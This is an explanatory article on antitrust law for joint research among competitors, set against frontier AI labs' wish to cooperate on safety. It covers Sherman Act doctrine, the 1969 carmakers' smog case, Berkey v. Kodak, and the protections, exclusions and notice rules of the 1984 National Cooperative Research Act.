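# Antitrust law for joint research among competitors, from the 1984 National Cooperative Research Act to frontier AI labs

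## What antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, is the set of rules that keeps firms competing. It forbids competitors to fix prices or divide up customers, limits how a dominant firm may defend its position, and lets authorities block mergers. Joint research is a difficult case. Two competitors that set up a common laboratory agree to stop competing on some of their research, and agreements between competitors draw more suspicion under antitrust law than almost anything else a firm can do. But the laboratory may produce something that neither firm would have built alone.

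The US Congress gave joint research among competitors partial protection in the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. The European Union protects it through a block exemption, a regulation that exempts a whole class of agreements if they meet its conditions. The subject has become pressing again because some frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, want to cooperate on safety and fear that antitrust law prevents it. Understanding the special rules for joint research requires knowing the general rules on agreements between competitors.

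### Section 1 and the need for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the central US provision, outlaws any contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade. Courts have long read it as banning only unreasonable restraints, because any contract restrains the people who sign it and a literal reading would cover most of commerce. A plaintiff therefore has to prove both that the defendants made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

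Section 1 does not cover a firm's "wholly unilateral" conduct, according to the Supreme Court's *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), which also established that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as one firm. A manufacturer may decide on its own to drop a line of research or delay a product without breaching Section 1, however much customers lose. Section 2 of the same act does apply to single firms, but only to those that monopolize a market or try to. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the Supreme Court gave two reasons for treating agreements differently. An agreement between rivals deprives the market of "independent centers of decisionmaking". It is also a discrete act that a court can examine and prohibit without interfering in ordinary business, whereas a general ban on harmful independent decisions would put judges in charge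 of routine management.

Rivals often behave alike without having agreed to anything. This is lawful by itself, even when a few large firms watch each other and adjust their prices or output accordingly, which is called "conscious parallelism". A complaint has to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers sued the regional companies left over from the break-up of AT&T, which had all resisted newcomers and stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed because each company had its own reasons to do both.

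*American Needle* concerned a company that the 32 teams of the National Football League jointly owned and used to license their logos. When the company gave one manufacturer an exclusive licence for headwear, a rival hat maker sued. The teams argued that for this purpose they were a single enterprise, which cannot conspire with itself. The Court disagreed because the teams compete to supply trademarks to hat makers, and licensing through a jointly owned company does not change that. It held that the licence was subject to Section 1, without deciding whether it was illegal. By the same reasoning, rivals cannot escape Section 1 just by giving their joint research laboratory its own name, staff and board.

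### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Once there is an agreement, everything turns on whether it is unreasonable, and US courts decide that in one of two ways.

Under the per se rule, some agreements between competitors are illegal whatever their reasons or effects. These include agreements to fix prices, divide markets, or restrict output, which means making, selling or developing less than the competitors otherwise would. Defendants may not argue that their prices were fair or that their industry was in trouble. Such agreements "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output", according to the Supreme Court's *Ohio et al. v. American Express Co. et al* (2018), so a full trial of each one would cost a great deal and almost never change the result. Because the rule depends on how a type of agreement usually turns out, courts are slow to extend it to arrangements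 they have not seen before. In *NCAA v. Alston*, a case about limits on the pay of college athletes, the Supreme Court (2021) said that judges need considerable experience with a type of restraint before they hold it illegal per se.

Everything else falls under the rule of reason, under which a court weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. *American Express* sets out three steps, with the burden of proof moving between the parties. To illustrate these steps, suppose two battery makers together sell 60 percent of the cells used in electric cars. They agree to do all their research on a new chemistry in a shared laboratory and to close their separate programmes, and a carmaker sues.

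1. The carmaker must first prove a substantial harm to competition. It can do so directly, by showing that prices rose, output fell or quality declined, or indirectly, by showing that the two firms have market power and adding some evidence that the agreement harms competition. Here it might show that two research programmes became one and that the new battery arrived later than either firm had planned.
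2. If the carmaker succeeds, the battery makers must show a benefit to competition. They might prove that one of them understood the chemistry and the other the manufacturing, so that neither could have finished alone.
3. If they succeed, the carmaker can still win by showing that the firms could reasonably have achieved the same benefit with less harm, for instance by sharing the laboratory while each kept its own programme open.

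The amount of evidence a court needs varies. A court usually has to define the relevant market before it can assess market power, though the Supreme Court noted in *American Express* that it had been less exacting where competitors had agreed not to compete in some way. In *Alston*, the Court described a spectrum with ventures too small to harm competition at one end. Its example was a group of moving companies with about 6 percent of their market. If they cut their output, the companies with the other 94 percent would take the business. At the other end are agreements so plainly harmful that a court can reject them after a "quick look". Most restrictions in joint ventures fall between the two and get the full inquiry, and the Court warned against treating its three steps as a "rote checklist". The college sports association argued that it should get a brief and deferential review because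 it was a joint venture, but the Court refused.

Courts count only benefits to competition, which matters for any project with a public purpose. *Alston* cites a 1978 case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Supreme Court called the argument a frontal assault on the policy of the Sherman Act. In 1990 it gave a similar answer to defence lawyers who had jointly refused court appointments until their fees went up, whatever social good the boycott might have done. A safer product can still count as a benefit if buyers want it and the agreement helps to supply it. But the claim that competition itself is dangerous in a particular industry is one for Congress to consider, and Congress has written exemptions for farm cooperatives, insurers and newspapers.

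### Ancillary restraints

Almost every joint project includes promises that would look suspect on their own. The battery makers, for example, will need to settle who owns the patents from the laboratory. Suppose they agree to own them jointly and to license a third company only if both consent. This limits competition, because each firm could otherwise have sold licences on its own terms. But without some such promise, either partner could take the results to the other's worst rival, and neither would send its best chemists. Lawyers call such a promise an ancillary restraint, meaning a limit on competition that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project.

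The ancillary restraints doctrine comes from an 1898 opinion by William Howard Taft, then a judge and later president and chief justice. *The Ancillary Restraints Doctrine after Dagher* (Werden, 2007) traces it from that opinion to its modern form. Taft thought that ancillary restraints were lawful and all others unlawful. Today an ancillary restraint escapes the per se rule, but the court still judges it under the rule of reason, where the defendants may lose. If the battery makers also agreed on the price of their existing cells, that agreement would not be ancillary to their laboratory, because research on a new chemistry does not depend on the price of the old one. Lawyers call such an agreement naked, and the per se rule applies to it.

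Texaco and Shell combined their US refining and gasoline marketing in a joint venture that sold both brands at one price, and plaintiffs called this price fixing. In *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a legitimate venture may price the goods it sells. Pricing is part of the venture's core activity, so the ancillary restraints doctrine does not apply to it. That doctrine governs what the partners promise about their conduct outside the venture. By that reasoning, a court might treat the battery makers' patent clause as part of the laboratory itself and judge the two together under the rule of reason. In another case, two record companies jointly released the third album of the Three Tenors and agreed not to promote the first two, which they had released separately. The companies argued that promotion of the old albums would free-ride on the launch of the new one. The Federal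 Trade Commission found the agreement unlawful, and a federal appeals court upheld the finding, rejecting the free-riding justification as a matter of law.

Research partners face the same temptation whenever a joint invention threatens products they already sell. Werden adds that even a truly ancillary restraint can make the whole project unlawful if its harm outweighs the venture's benefits.

### Who can sue, and for how much

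Several kinds of plaintiff can enforce these rules in the United States. The Justice Department can bring civil cases, and only it can bring criminal ones. A breach of Section 1 is a felony, punishable by fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and up to ten years in prison for an individual, according to the text in NetChoice's *Sherman Act (1890)*. Criminal cases concern price fixing, bid rigging and the division of markets, so honest research partners have little reason to fear one. The Federal Trade Commission brings civil cases under its own statute, which bans unfair methods of competition, including anything that violates the Sherman Act. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents or under their own states' antitrust laws.

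Customers, suppliers and competitors who say that an agreement cost them money can also sue. These private plaintiffs bring most antitrust cases, according to a Federal Trade Commission statement quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). No agency can stop them from suing, so a project that the Justice Department has reviewed and chosen not to challenge may still end up in court.

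Under the U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured* (2024), a private plaintiff who wins recovers treble damages (three times the proven loss), the cost of the suit, and a reasonable attorney's fee. A defendant who wins still pays its own lawyers. Many of these suits are class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position, so small overcharges to millions of buyers add up to very large claims. In *Twombly*, two named plaintiffs proposed to sue for at least 90% of the customers who paid for a local phone line or fast internet access in the continental United States.

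Treble damages can deter even firms that expect to win in court, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the battery makers' laboratory would save them $20 million, but their lawyers see a 5 percent chance that a class of car buyers will prove a loss of $200 million. With ordinary damages, the expected cost is $10 million, and the laboratory is worth building. With treble damages, it is $30 million before legal fees, and the firms would not build it. The 1984 Act later reduced this expected cost by limiting plaintiffs to their actual loss (detrebling) if the partners had notified the government of their project.

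Legal fees are also a deterrent. Before trial, each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, a process called discovery. In *Twombly*, the Supreme Court cited a report that discovery can make up as much as 90 percent of the cost of a lawsuit, and it observed that the prospect of this expense pushes defendants to settle "even anemic cases". The Court's remedy was to let judges dismiss a complaint early if it does not plausibly suggest an agreement. That does little for research partners, who have signed a contract and perhaps announced it to the press. Their dispute is over whether the agreement was reasonable. Under the rule of reason, the answer depends on the market and the agreement's effects, which often cannot be determined without discovery.

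### Article 101

The European Union's counterpart to Section 1, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, divides the analysis differently. Paragraph 1 forbids agreements between firms, decisions of their associations and "concerted practices" that may affect trade between member states and that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include limits on technical development. Paragraph 3 exempts an agreement if the firms prove that it meets four conditions: it improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, it gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, it contains only restrictions indispensable to those aims, and it does not enable the firms to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. The EU is fairly optimistic that joint research meets the first two conditions. According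 to the current research regulation, of 2023, which Felstead quotes, joint work should bring progress chiefly where the partners contribute complementary skills or assets, and consumers should gain from new products, earlier launches or lower prices.

### The problem with joint research

Rivals can save money by doing research together. If two battery makers would each spend $300 million to answer the same question, they can share one project and spend $150 million each. Some research also happens that otherwise would not, because a firm that could not survive losing $300 million on a failed chemistry might survive losing half that. And if competitors can copy a discovery cheaply, a firm has less reason to pay for it alone and more reason to share the cost with the firms likely to copy it.

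The same laboratory could also harm competition. The American Bar Association's *Joint Ventures*, a chapter of its antitrust treatise, warns that a joint venture can become a venue for collusion between its parent companies and can create or increase their market power. Suppose both battery makers earn good money on the old chemistry, and the new one would wipe out those profits. If they work separately, neither dares to delay, because the other may develop the new chemistry first. In a shared laboratory, they can both delay without an explicit agreement, by setting a modest budget and a cautious timetable. Their engineers also meet every week, so each firm learns what the other plans to launch, when, and at roughly what cost. This knowledge can help them avoid competing hard on price. The contract that founded the laboratory could be the same whether the venture helps or harms competition.

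## Joint research under antitrust law before 1984

Congress passed no law specifically on joint research until 1984. Before then, US courts judged it under the same general statutes as any other agreement between firms, but such cases were rare. According to Wright's *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* (1986), no court had ever held joint research itself illegal. In a 1948 case about patent licences, the Supreme Court remarked that research shared between competitors would not necessarily break the law.

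Company lawyers worried more about rulings on other kinds of joint venture. In 1951 the Supreme Court refused to excuse agreements to suppress competition merely because the parties called their project a joint venture. In 1972 it applied the per se rule to the licensing rules of Topco, a cooperative through which regional supermarket chains sold groceries under a shared brand. Wright points out that the firms in these cases had used their ventures to fix prices, divide markets or pool products, and that none of the ventures did research. By the late 1970s the Court was also moving towards the rule of reason for ventures that made their partners more efficient, but it had never overruled the older cases. A lawyer advising two battery makers in 1980 could have told them only that a court would probably apply the rule of reason.

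Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger provision, was another possible obstacle. It forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and it could apply if the partners set up a jointly owned company or transferred patents to it. In *United States v. Penn-Olin*, a 1964 case about a chemical plant, the Supreme Court said that a joint venture can harm competition by removing a company that would otherwise have stayed outside the market but threatened to enter. That argument can often be made against research partners, since each might have tried the project alone. Still, the government had never won a case against a research venture under Section 7.

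### The smog case

The government came closest to attacking joint research in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*. In 1955 the American carmakers agreed, through their trade association, to license one another's patents on pollution controls for cars. They also exchanged technical reports through expert panels. According to TIME's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy*, published the week after the government sued, federal officials had encouraged the companies to work on these devices together.

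The Justice Department claimed that they had used the arrangement to hold the devices back. Its suit made the front page of the *New York Times* on January 11, 1969, according to the history website Pop History Dig. The defendants were General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and the association, and the department listed seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators without suing them. It alleged a conspiracy going back to 1953, and TIME reported three main charges:

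- General Motors had developed a device that fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine, at a cost to the buyer of $5 to $10. The companies fitted it to all cars from the 1963 models onward. They could have done so a year earlier, the department said, but had agreed to wait.
- Executives had said that it would be "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models. The companies then did exactly that, and only because firms outside the industry had developed similar devices.
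- The companies had used their patent agreement to limit what they would pay outsiders for pollution-control patents.

The carmakers denied everything. Chrysler argued that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work on pollution that the government said it wanted.

Incentives were central to the case. A better battery brings in customers, but few drivers in the 1960s would have paid extra for cleaner exhaust. Wright explains that success would have raised the carmakers' costs without raising demand, and that their joint program had no deadline. A slow project therefore suited every partner. If the department was right, the second charge shows why the companies would have needed an agreement. One carmaker that moved early could have exposed the others by doing what they all claimed was impossible.

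The parties settled on October 29, 1969, so no court ever decided whether the charges were true. They settled through a consent decree, an agreement that a judge makes enforceable as a court order. According to the legal reporter ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), the decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards.

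New York City appealed the decree, but the Supreme Court of the United States (1970) left it standing that March. In August, fifteen states, led by Washington and Illinois, asked the Court to hear their own suit against the same defendants. Private plaintiffs also sued. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), the carmakers argued that a court could only forbid future misconduct, which the decree already did.

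The decree lasted, in weaker form, until 1987. The Justice Department and the companies at first agreed not to renew it, and the court approved. In November 1981 the court withdrew its approval because they had skipped a step required by Congress, a public explanation by the department of how relaxing the decree would affect competition. A year later, in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California replaced the old terms with new ones for a final five years. The companies still could not conspire to hold back pollution controls, agree to delay installing them, or agree not to file separate statements with regulators. But they could now file joint statements, and the new terms had no general ban on exchanging confidential information. The judgment also expressly allowed the carmakers to make otherwise lawful agreements for joint research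 on pollution controls.

The terms entitled anyone who asked to a free licence to the pollution-control patents that the companies had shared under the 1955 agreement. The association had to give the Environmental Protection Agency the technical reports from the two years before the original decree. The list of those reports runs to more than twenty pages and includes Ford's work on ceramic exhaust reactors and papers on catalytic converters from Toyota and General Motors. So the carmakers had done a good deal of real research together, whatever they had also agreed about when to use it. They also had to send the Justice Department a copy of certain kinds of later agreement, such as one to license each other's future patents or to restrict publicity about research.

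Read closely, the case was reassuring for honest research partners, because the government objected to the delay and left room for the research. But a company's lawyers could also see it as a warning, because the carmakers had started a joint project with official encouragement and then faced a federal suit, claims by fifteen states, and private litigation that was still running four years later.

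### *Berkey Photo v. Eastman Kodak*

A private plaintiff brought the other leading case, and the research partners in it did not compete with each other. Kodak dominated the market for cameras and film but made no flash devices. In 1967 Sylvania offered it a new flash, the magicube, which needed no battery. Kodak agreed to develop and market the magicube jointly, on condition that Sylvania tell no other camera maker about it. General Electric later brought Kodak a different flash and accepted a similar condition. When the new flashes appeared, only Kodak had cameras that worked with them.

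Berkey, a competitor in cameras and photo finishing, sued. A jury found the secrecy agreements an unreasonable restraint of trade, and in 1979 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the jury had enough evidence for that finding. The agreement on General Electric's flash hurt Kodak's case most. According to the court, General Electric had kept a desirable product off the market for two years, for no technical reason, solely because the delay suited Kodak. The court said Kodak's argument that the agreement promoted innovation had a "hollow ring".

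Berkey had also claimed that Kodak, as a monopolist, should have told its competitors about its inventions in advance. The court refused to require this because such a duty would discourage firms from inventing. Kodak could keep its own laboratory's secrets but needed a good reason to make another company keep secrets for it.

The Second Circuit applied the rule of reason to joint development in general. It said a court might consider the partners' size and market shares, what each contributed and gained, whether one of them would have done the work alone or with a smaller partner, and whether the restrictions fitted the project's purpose. It called for particular care when one partner was a monopolist. The court did not ban such ventures, because in some markets only the dominant firm can afford to develop a partner's invention, which may otherwise go undeveloped.

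All this is sensible, but it would not have helped a company much in planning a project. Deciding whether a partner would have gone ahead alone means guessing about events that never happened, and in *Berkey* a jury did this years afterwards. Wright also draws a broader lesson from the opinion, that a venture with market power might have to share its results with outsiders who could not compete without them and could not easily reproduce them. Firms considering a joint laboratory could not be sure of keeping their discoveries to themselves.

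### The 1980 guide

The Justice Department tried to calm these fears in its 1980 *Antitrust Guide Concerning Research Joint Ventures*. Its analysis depended on the kind of research, the identity of the partners, the state of the industry, and the restrictions the partners accepted. In the department's view, basic research with few restrictions in an industry with many competitors would not violate the antitrust laws. Partners that did not compete with each other would seldom have a problem, nor would competitors with small market shares if they avoided unreasonable restrictions. The department added that it had never challenged a pure research venture without such restrictions.

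Large competitors in industries with few other firms most wanted guidance, but the guide helped them least. They had to work out whether they would otherwise have done the research separately, in which case the venture reduced competition. The department admitted that the variety of ventures made it hard to write rules for every case. Wright notes that the guide bound neither the courts nor the department that wrote it. In March 1984 a lawyer writing in *Computer Lawyer* still warned that joint ventures had no "safe harbor" and that companies formed them at their own risk.

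### Japan and MCC

This uncertainty may have become a concern beyond lawyers because American industry was doing poorly. From 1965 to 1980, the United States lost world market share in seven of ten high-technology sectors, including electronics and scientific instruments. By 1984, its current account deficit, the broadest measure of the trade gap, exceeded $100 billion a year.

Many members of Congress thought Japan handled research collaboration better. Its trade ministry, MITI, could approve joint research by competing firms and exempt them from the country's antimonopoly law. Senator Dennis DeConcini complained that Japanese companies could work together on computers, microelectronics, lasers and robots. The comparison was accurate, but MITI also organized large projects and helped pay for them, so any Japanese success may not have been due to antitrust law alone.

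People also disagreed about the economic problem and its causes. *The Administration's Legislation* (Morron 1985) lists inflation, high taxes on savings and government intervention among the other explanations for slower innovation. Company spending on research had been growing again since the late 1970s, by 6.6 percent a year from 1976 to 1984, according to a congressional staff study that Wright cites. William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division from 1981 to early 1984, strongly disputed the popular theory that foreign competitors' gains in the American market had dragged down the whole economy. He still supported changing the law, because he generally preferred less government intervention in markets.

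The test case was Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a computer research company in Austin, Texas, whose more than twenty shareholders included Control Data, Kodak, Boeing and National Semiconductor. MCC planned long-term work on computer architecture, software, and chip design and packaging to help its members keep up with the leading Japanese and American computer makers. Control Data estimated that investing $14 million would give it access, within three years, to research costing about $119 million.

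MCC could not easily argue that its members were too small to do research alone, since all but two were among the 500 largest American companies. On January 27, 1983, Joseph Alioto, a prominent plaintiffs' lawyer, wrote to the chairmen of MCC's shareholder companies and threatened to sue. MCC's founders told Congress that fear of such suits had made many companies hesitate to join. The shareholders still invested a total of $600 million and hired 260 scientists. MCC's president, Admiral Bobby Inman, became one of the most persistent advocates of a new law and testified at almost every hearing.

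### The bills and the evidence of deterrence

The first joint research bill of the new Congress reached the House on its opening day, January 3, 1983, and the House and Senate judiciary committees considered ten such bills over the next eighteen months. Two earlier bills had appeared in the previous Congress, according to IPMall's *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* (1984), a list of the legislative documents. In June 1983 two House science subcommittees held two days of hearings titled "Japanese Technological Advances and Possible U.S. Responses Using Research Joint Ventures", and the Senate Judiciary Committee began its own hearings on the first of those days.

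President Reagan sent Congress a broader bill that September. It covered patent and copyright licensing as well as joint research, though the Justice Department later withdrew its proposals on patent pools for further study. Baxter, in *Antitrust Law and the Stimulation of Technological Invention and Innovation* (1983), had wanted to go further and end treble damages for all conduct that courts judge under the rule of reason.

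Supporters told Congress that fear of antitrust liability kept American firms from doing useful research together. The Assistant Secretary of Commerce, Bruce Merrifield, testified that no major company's lawyer would let a chief executive risk treble damages and criminal penalties for pooled research. The enforcement record gave little support to such a strong fear. The Justice Department had never brought criminal charges against research partners, and Baxter told Congress that no lawyer would seriously claim that the threat of prosecution had deterred a genuine project. The department's one civil case against joint research, the smog case, was about an alleged agreement to delay.

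Private suits for treble damages were a more plausible deterrent, and Alioto's letter showed that someone was ready to bring one. Baxter attributed the uncertainty to the lack of precedent, and the administration argued that the risk of a mistaken ruling discouraged firms from ventures that were good for competition.

When committees asked for examples, though, Justice Department officials could not name a single venture that firms had abandoned because of antitrust law. The general counsel of the National Science Foundation, Charles Herz, had found only 21 ventures formed from 1977 to 1979 that did research but no production or marketing. Antitrust law may not be the reason there were so few. Joseph Brodley, a law professor, testified that joint ventures put executives off because they are hard to manage. Partners argue over priorities and where to put the laboratory, and a venture with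 two equal owners can deadlock. Some companies also refuse to share what they know. Monsanto, for instance, would not work on biotechnology with DuPont or Dow. Lawrence Sullivan, another law professor, wrote to the Senate committee in March 1984 that there was no evidence that antitrust concerns had deterred any economically useful venture limited to research.

The lack of examples does not settle whether antitrust law deterred joint research, because a project abandoned on a lawyer's advice leaves no public record, and a company has little reason to announce that it once considered a plan of doubtful legality. But the supporters had the backing of the administration and much of industry, and their best example was a venture that had raised $600 million under the old law. The testimony about hesitant companies came from a lawyer at Control Data, one of MCC's shareholders. The hearings showed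 that firms were afraid of being sued, and may well have shown that this fear made ventures harder to assemble, but they did not show how much research the country had lost because of it.

Almost no one in private industry opposed the bill that became the National Cooperative Research Act, and the two parties differed mainly over how far it should go. Senator Robert Dole, a Republican, wrote that joint research ventures by definition pose little risk to competition, while Democrats such as Howard Metzenbaum were reluctant to weaken private suits. The House passed its version by 417 votes to 0 on May 1, 1984, and the Senate passed a similar one by 97 to 0 on July 31. A conference committee settled the remaining disputes over the definition of a research venture, the duty to notify the government and the payment of defendants' legal fees. Reagan signed the Act on October 11. Its sponsors called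 it a clarification of existing law. Wright agrees as far as the rule of reason is concerned, because courts would probably have applied it anyway, but points out that limiting private plaintiffs to their actual losses changed the law.

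## The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984

The 1984 Act gives research partners three protections. Courts must judge their venture under the rule of reason, a plaintiff who brings a baseless suit must pay the partners' legal costs, and a plaintiff who wins recovers the actual loss instead of three times as much. The first two protections apply automatically to any venture that fits the Act's definition, but the limit on damages applies only if the partners have notified the government.

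These provisions are now sections 4301 to 4305 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code. Congress extended them in 1993 to joint production and in 2004 to organizations that write technical standards, but the protections for research still work the same way.

### The definition

In Public Law 98-462, the Act as Congress passed it in 1984, a "joint research and development venture" is any group of activities by two or more persons for one or more of these purposes:

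- theoretical analysis, experiments, or the systematic study of phenomena
- the development or testing of basic engineering techniques
- the practical application of scientific findings for experiment and demonstration, which includes making and testing prototypes
- the collection, exchange and analysis of research information

The partners may run a laboratory, keep its results secret, apply for patents and grant licences.

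The Act defines a joint research and development venture by what the partners do. Two battery makers can therefore qualify without founding a company if they make a research contract, or even try to make one. Because exchanging research information is itself a qualifying purpose, they would also qualify if they kept separate laboratories and only shared test results.

The Act is less clear about how close to a finished product the partners may come. Its text covers prototypes, although Wright describes it as limited to basic research. The conference committee that settled the final wording denied protection to ventures whose sole purpose is to prepare a product for the market. Some lawyers concluded that partners could do a good deal of commercial work as long as they also did research. Wright disagreed and expected courts to judge any joint manufacturing under the older case law.

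### The exclusions

The 1984 text excludes three kinds of conduct from the Act's protection, even when the partners are in a genuine research venture. All three exclusions remain, with some changes, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*.

The Act protects competitors' exchange of information about costs, sales, profitability, prices, marketing or distribution only if the joint research reasonably requires it. For example, two battery makers choosing between cathode materials may need to know what each material costs, but they do not need each other's price lists for the cells they already sell.

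The Act also excludes agreements that restrict, require or otherwise involve a partner's production or marketing of any product. The 1984 text made an exception for proprietary information that the venture had developed, such as patents and trade secrets. The battery makers could therefore agree on how to license their new chemistry, but an agreement to stop selling the old cells on a certain date would fall outside the Act. In the smog case, the Justice Department alleged that the carmakers had agreed to wait a year before fitting a pollution device, and that agreement would also fall outside the Act. Their exchange of technical reports would probably have qualified.

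The remaining exclusion in the 1984 text concerns limits on what partners do outside the venture. They may not restrict or require the sale, licensing or sharing of inventions from outside the venture, or each other's participation in other research, unless they reasonably need the restriction to prevent misappropriation (theft or misuse) of the venture's results or of secrets a partner has contributed. A battery maker that shows its partner a secret process might reasonably insist that the partner's chemists temporarily stay off a rival project that uses the same process. A promise by both firms to give up all independent research is much harder to justify, and according to Wright the Justice Department would have regarded it as highly suspect. The department did not object to partners dividing up the research tasks, exchanging their earlier results, or keeping discoveries secret until they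 had patents.

The current list has eight exclusions. Most of the additions concern production, but two matter to any venture. One excludes any agreement that allocates a market with a competitor. The other is a catch-all for agreements that restrict or require a partner's other activities, alone or with others, and that the venture does not reasonably need.

Courts judge excluded conduct under ordinary antitrust law, without the Act's protections. Some of it may be legal, because the misappropriation test is narrower than the ancillary restraints doctrine. For example, each battery maker might promise to do no other work on the new chemistry, so that neither holds its best chemists back from the joint laboratory. That promise protects the partners' effort and has little to do with preventing misappropriation, so it probably falls outside the Act. A court could still find it reasonably necessary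 to the laboratory and apply the rule of reason.

### The guaranteed rule of reason

Section 4302 bars courts from holding the making or performance of a contract for a qualifying venture illegal per se. Courts must judge that conduct by its reasonableness, considering "all relevant factors affecting competition". This rule applies in both federal and state antitrust cases, so a plaintiff cannot avoid it by suing under a state statute. It also applies when the Federal Trade Commission acts against unfair methods of competition.

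The Act requires courts to consider factors that affect competition, so its wording adds no new basis for arguments about the public interest. Wright cites the Supreme Court's rejection of the engineers' safety argument as a sign that few other benefits count.

Congress also told courts to consider effects in "properly defined, relevant research and development markets". This was unusual in 1984, because there was little case law on such markets. A research market consists of firms competing to make discoveries, whether or not they sell anything yet. The conference committee included any firm with the ability and incentive to do comparable research, alone or with others. It told courts to look at each firm's objectives, facilities, technologies and other assets, and to consider foreign researchers. Wright would also consider universities, foundations and government laboratories if they do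 comparable work, but found it unclear whether Congress meant to count the federal government, which then carried out about half of all American research.

The aim is to identify everyone who could defeat a plan to slow the research. The two battery makers sell 60 percent of the cells in electric cars, but their joint laboratory leaves plenty of competition to discover a chemistry if a chemical company, two foreign manufacturers and a university team are also pursuing it. If nobody else has the equipment or skill to pursue it, the laboratory ends that competition.

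Shares of a research market are hard to measure because there are no sales to count. The Justice Department planned to estimate them from research spending, adjusted for each firm's capability. Courts also had to consider ordinary product markets. Wright explains that a venture might affect competition in today's products, in research, and in future products that the research makes possible. The 1993 amendments made this explicit, and section 4302 of the U.S. Code now lists product, process and service markets alongside research and development.

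The conference committee described four ways a research venture might harm competition, and worried most about ventures with too many members. Partners who must share a discovery with most of their competitors gain less by making it, and if they all follow the same line of research, a mistake sets back the whole industry. Baxter, the former antitrust chief, testified that a venture with 15 to 20 percent of the relevant research market was unlikely to cause harm. The committee thought a venture's size would rarely be a problem if four or five others as large could still form. It accepted that even an industry-wide venture might be lawful if the research needed one.

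A venture can also harm competition by keeping firms out. Baxter gave the example of research that is efficient only if firms with 51 percent of the market take part. The remaining firms might be unable to form an efficient venture of their own, and the partners might then have to admit them.

The committee's other two concerns were agreements to slow innovation or discourage the use of its results, and spillover, in which cooperation on research leads to collusion on the price or output of other products. Safeguards can reduce spillover. For example, the only four American manufacturers of centrifugal pumps planned a $6 million joint research program with an independent contractor in charge. Their representatives on its board had no responsibility for prices or marketing and had to keep records of every meeting and telephone call. The Justice Department reviewed the plan in 1985 and decided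 not to challenge it.

A venture's benefits are more likely to outweigh such harms when the research costs a great deal relative to what one firm could afford.

### The rule on legal fees

Ordinarily, only a winning plaintiff recovers its legal fees in an antitrust case. Under Section 4304, a defendant who substantially prevails in a case about a research venture also recovers its costs and a reasonable attorney's fee if the claim, or the way the plaintiff conducted the case, was "frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation, or in bad faith". A plaintiff who substantially prevails still recovers its costs and a reasonable attorney's fee. The court can reduce either side's award to compensate the other for misconduct of this kind during the lawsuit.

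The House had wanted the loser to pay the winner's legal fees in every case. The conference committee rejected this because it would have discouraged honest plaintiffs, whom Congress relied on to help enforce the antitrust laws. Instead, the committee borrowed a standard that the Supreme Court had developed for employment discrimination suits, under which a plaintiff who brings a reasonable case and loses owes nothing for the defendants' lawyers. A plaintiff who brings a baseless suit may have to pay for several legal teams, because a joint venture has at least two members. When a state attorney general sues on behalf of residents, a winning defendant can recover fees only if the attorney general acted in bad faith or for similarly improper reasons.

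### Detrebling and notice

Section 4303 limits a successful plaintiff to the actual loss, interest on that loss, and the cost of the suit, including a reasonable attorney's fee. Interest runs from the earliest date the plaintiff can establish an injury until the judgment, unless the court finds that unjust. The limit also applies to damages claims by states and claims under state antitrust laws.

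Under the U.S. Code, the limit applies only if the claim results from conduct within the scope of a notice the partners have filed and the plaintiff sued after the notice took effect. A customer who sues before then can still recover treble damages. The partners also lose the limit if they violate an antitrust decree or order that a court or agency has already issued against the same conduct as part of a joint venture.

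To obtain the limit, one of the partners must file a written notice with both the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing the agreement. The notice must identify the partners and describe the nature and objectives of the venture. It need not include a budget, a market share or a list of experiments. But the conference committee said that a description such as "research and development to promote the mutual interests of the parties" would not be enough.

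One of the agencies, in practice the Justice Department, must then publish a shorter notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, within 30 days. The department's template, *Joint Venture Notice*, has spaces for the partners' names and locations and the general area of their work, and includes a statement that they filed for the purpose of "limiting the recovery of antitrust plaintiffs to actual damages". The protection begins on publication, or after 30 days if the government is late.

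Research partners must accept publicity to avoid treble damages. Customers and competitors can see who is working with whom and on what, which some firms may prefer to keep private. The American Bar Association had suggested that Congress free research partners from treble damages without making them report to the government. Congress kept the notice but limited what outsiders could learn from it. The partners see the text before publication and can withdraw their filing if they dislike it, but they then give up the limit on damages. Section 4305 in the U.S. Code (2011) exempts the rest of the filing from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act.

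The partners must keep the notice up to date. If they fail to report a change in membership within 90 days, every member loses the limit on damages. They need a further notice to cover a new line of research, but work already reported stays protected. The Department of Justice's *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, a guide for the department's staff, warns that the protection depends on the adequacy of the notice. The conference committee was willing to forgive technical omissions by partners who tried in good faith to comply.

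Publishing a notice does not mean that the agencies approve the venture or certify that it is lawful, and nobody can use their handling of the notice as evidence for or against an antitrust claim. A firm that decides not to file is still covered by the rule of reason and the fee rule, and a court may not infer from that decision that the firm has something to hide.

### What a $10 million loss costs

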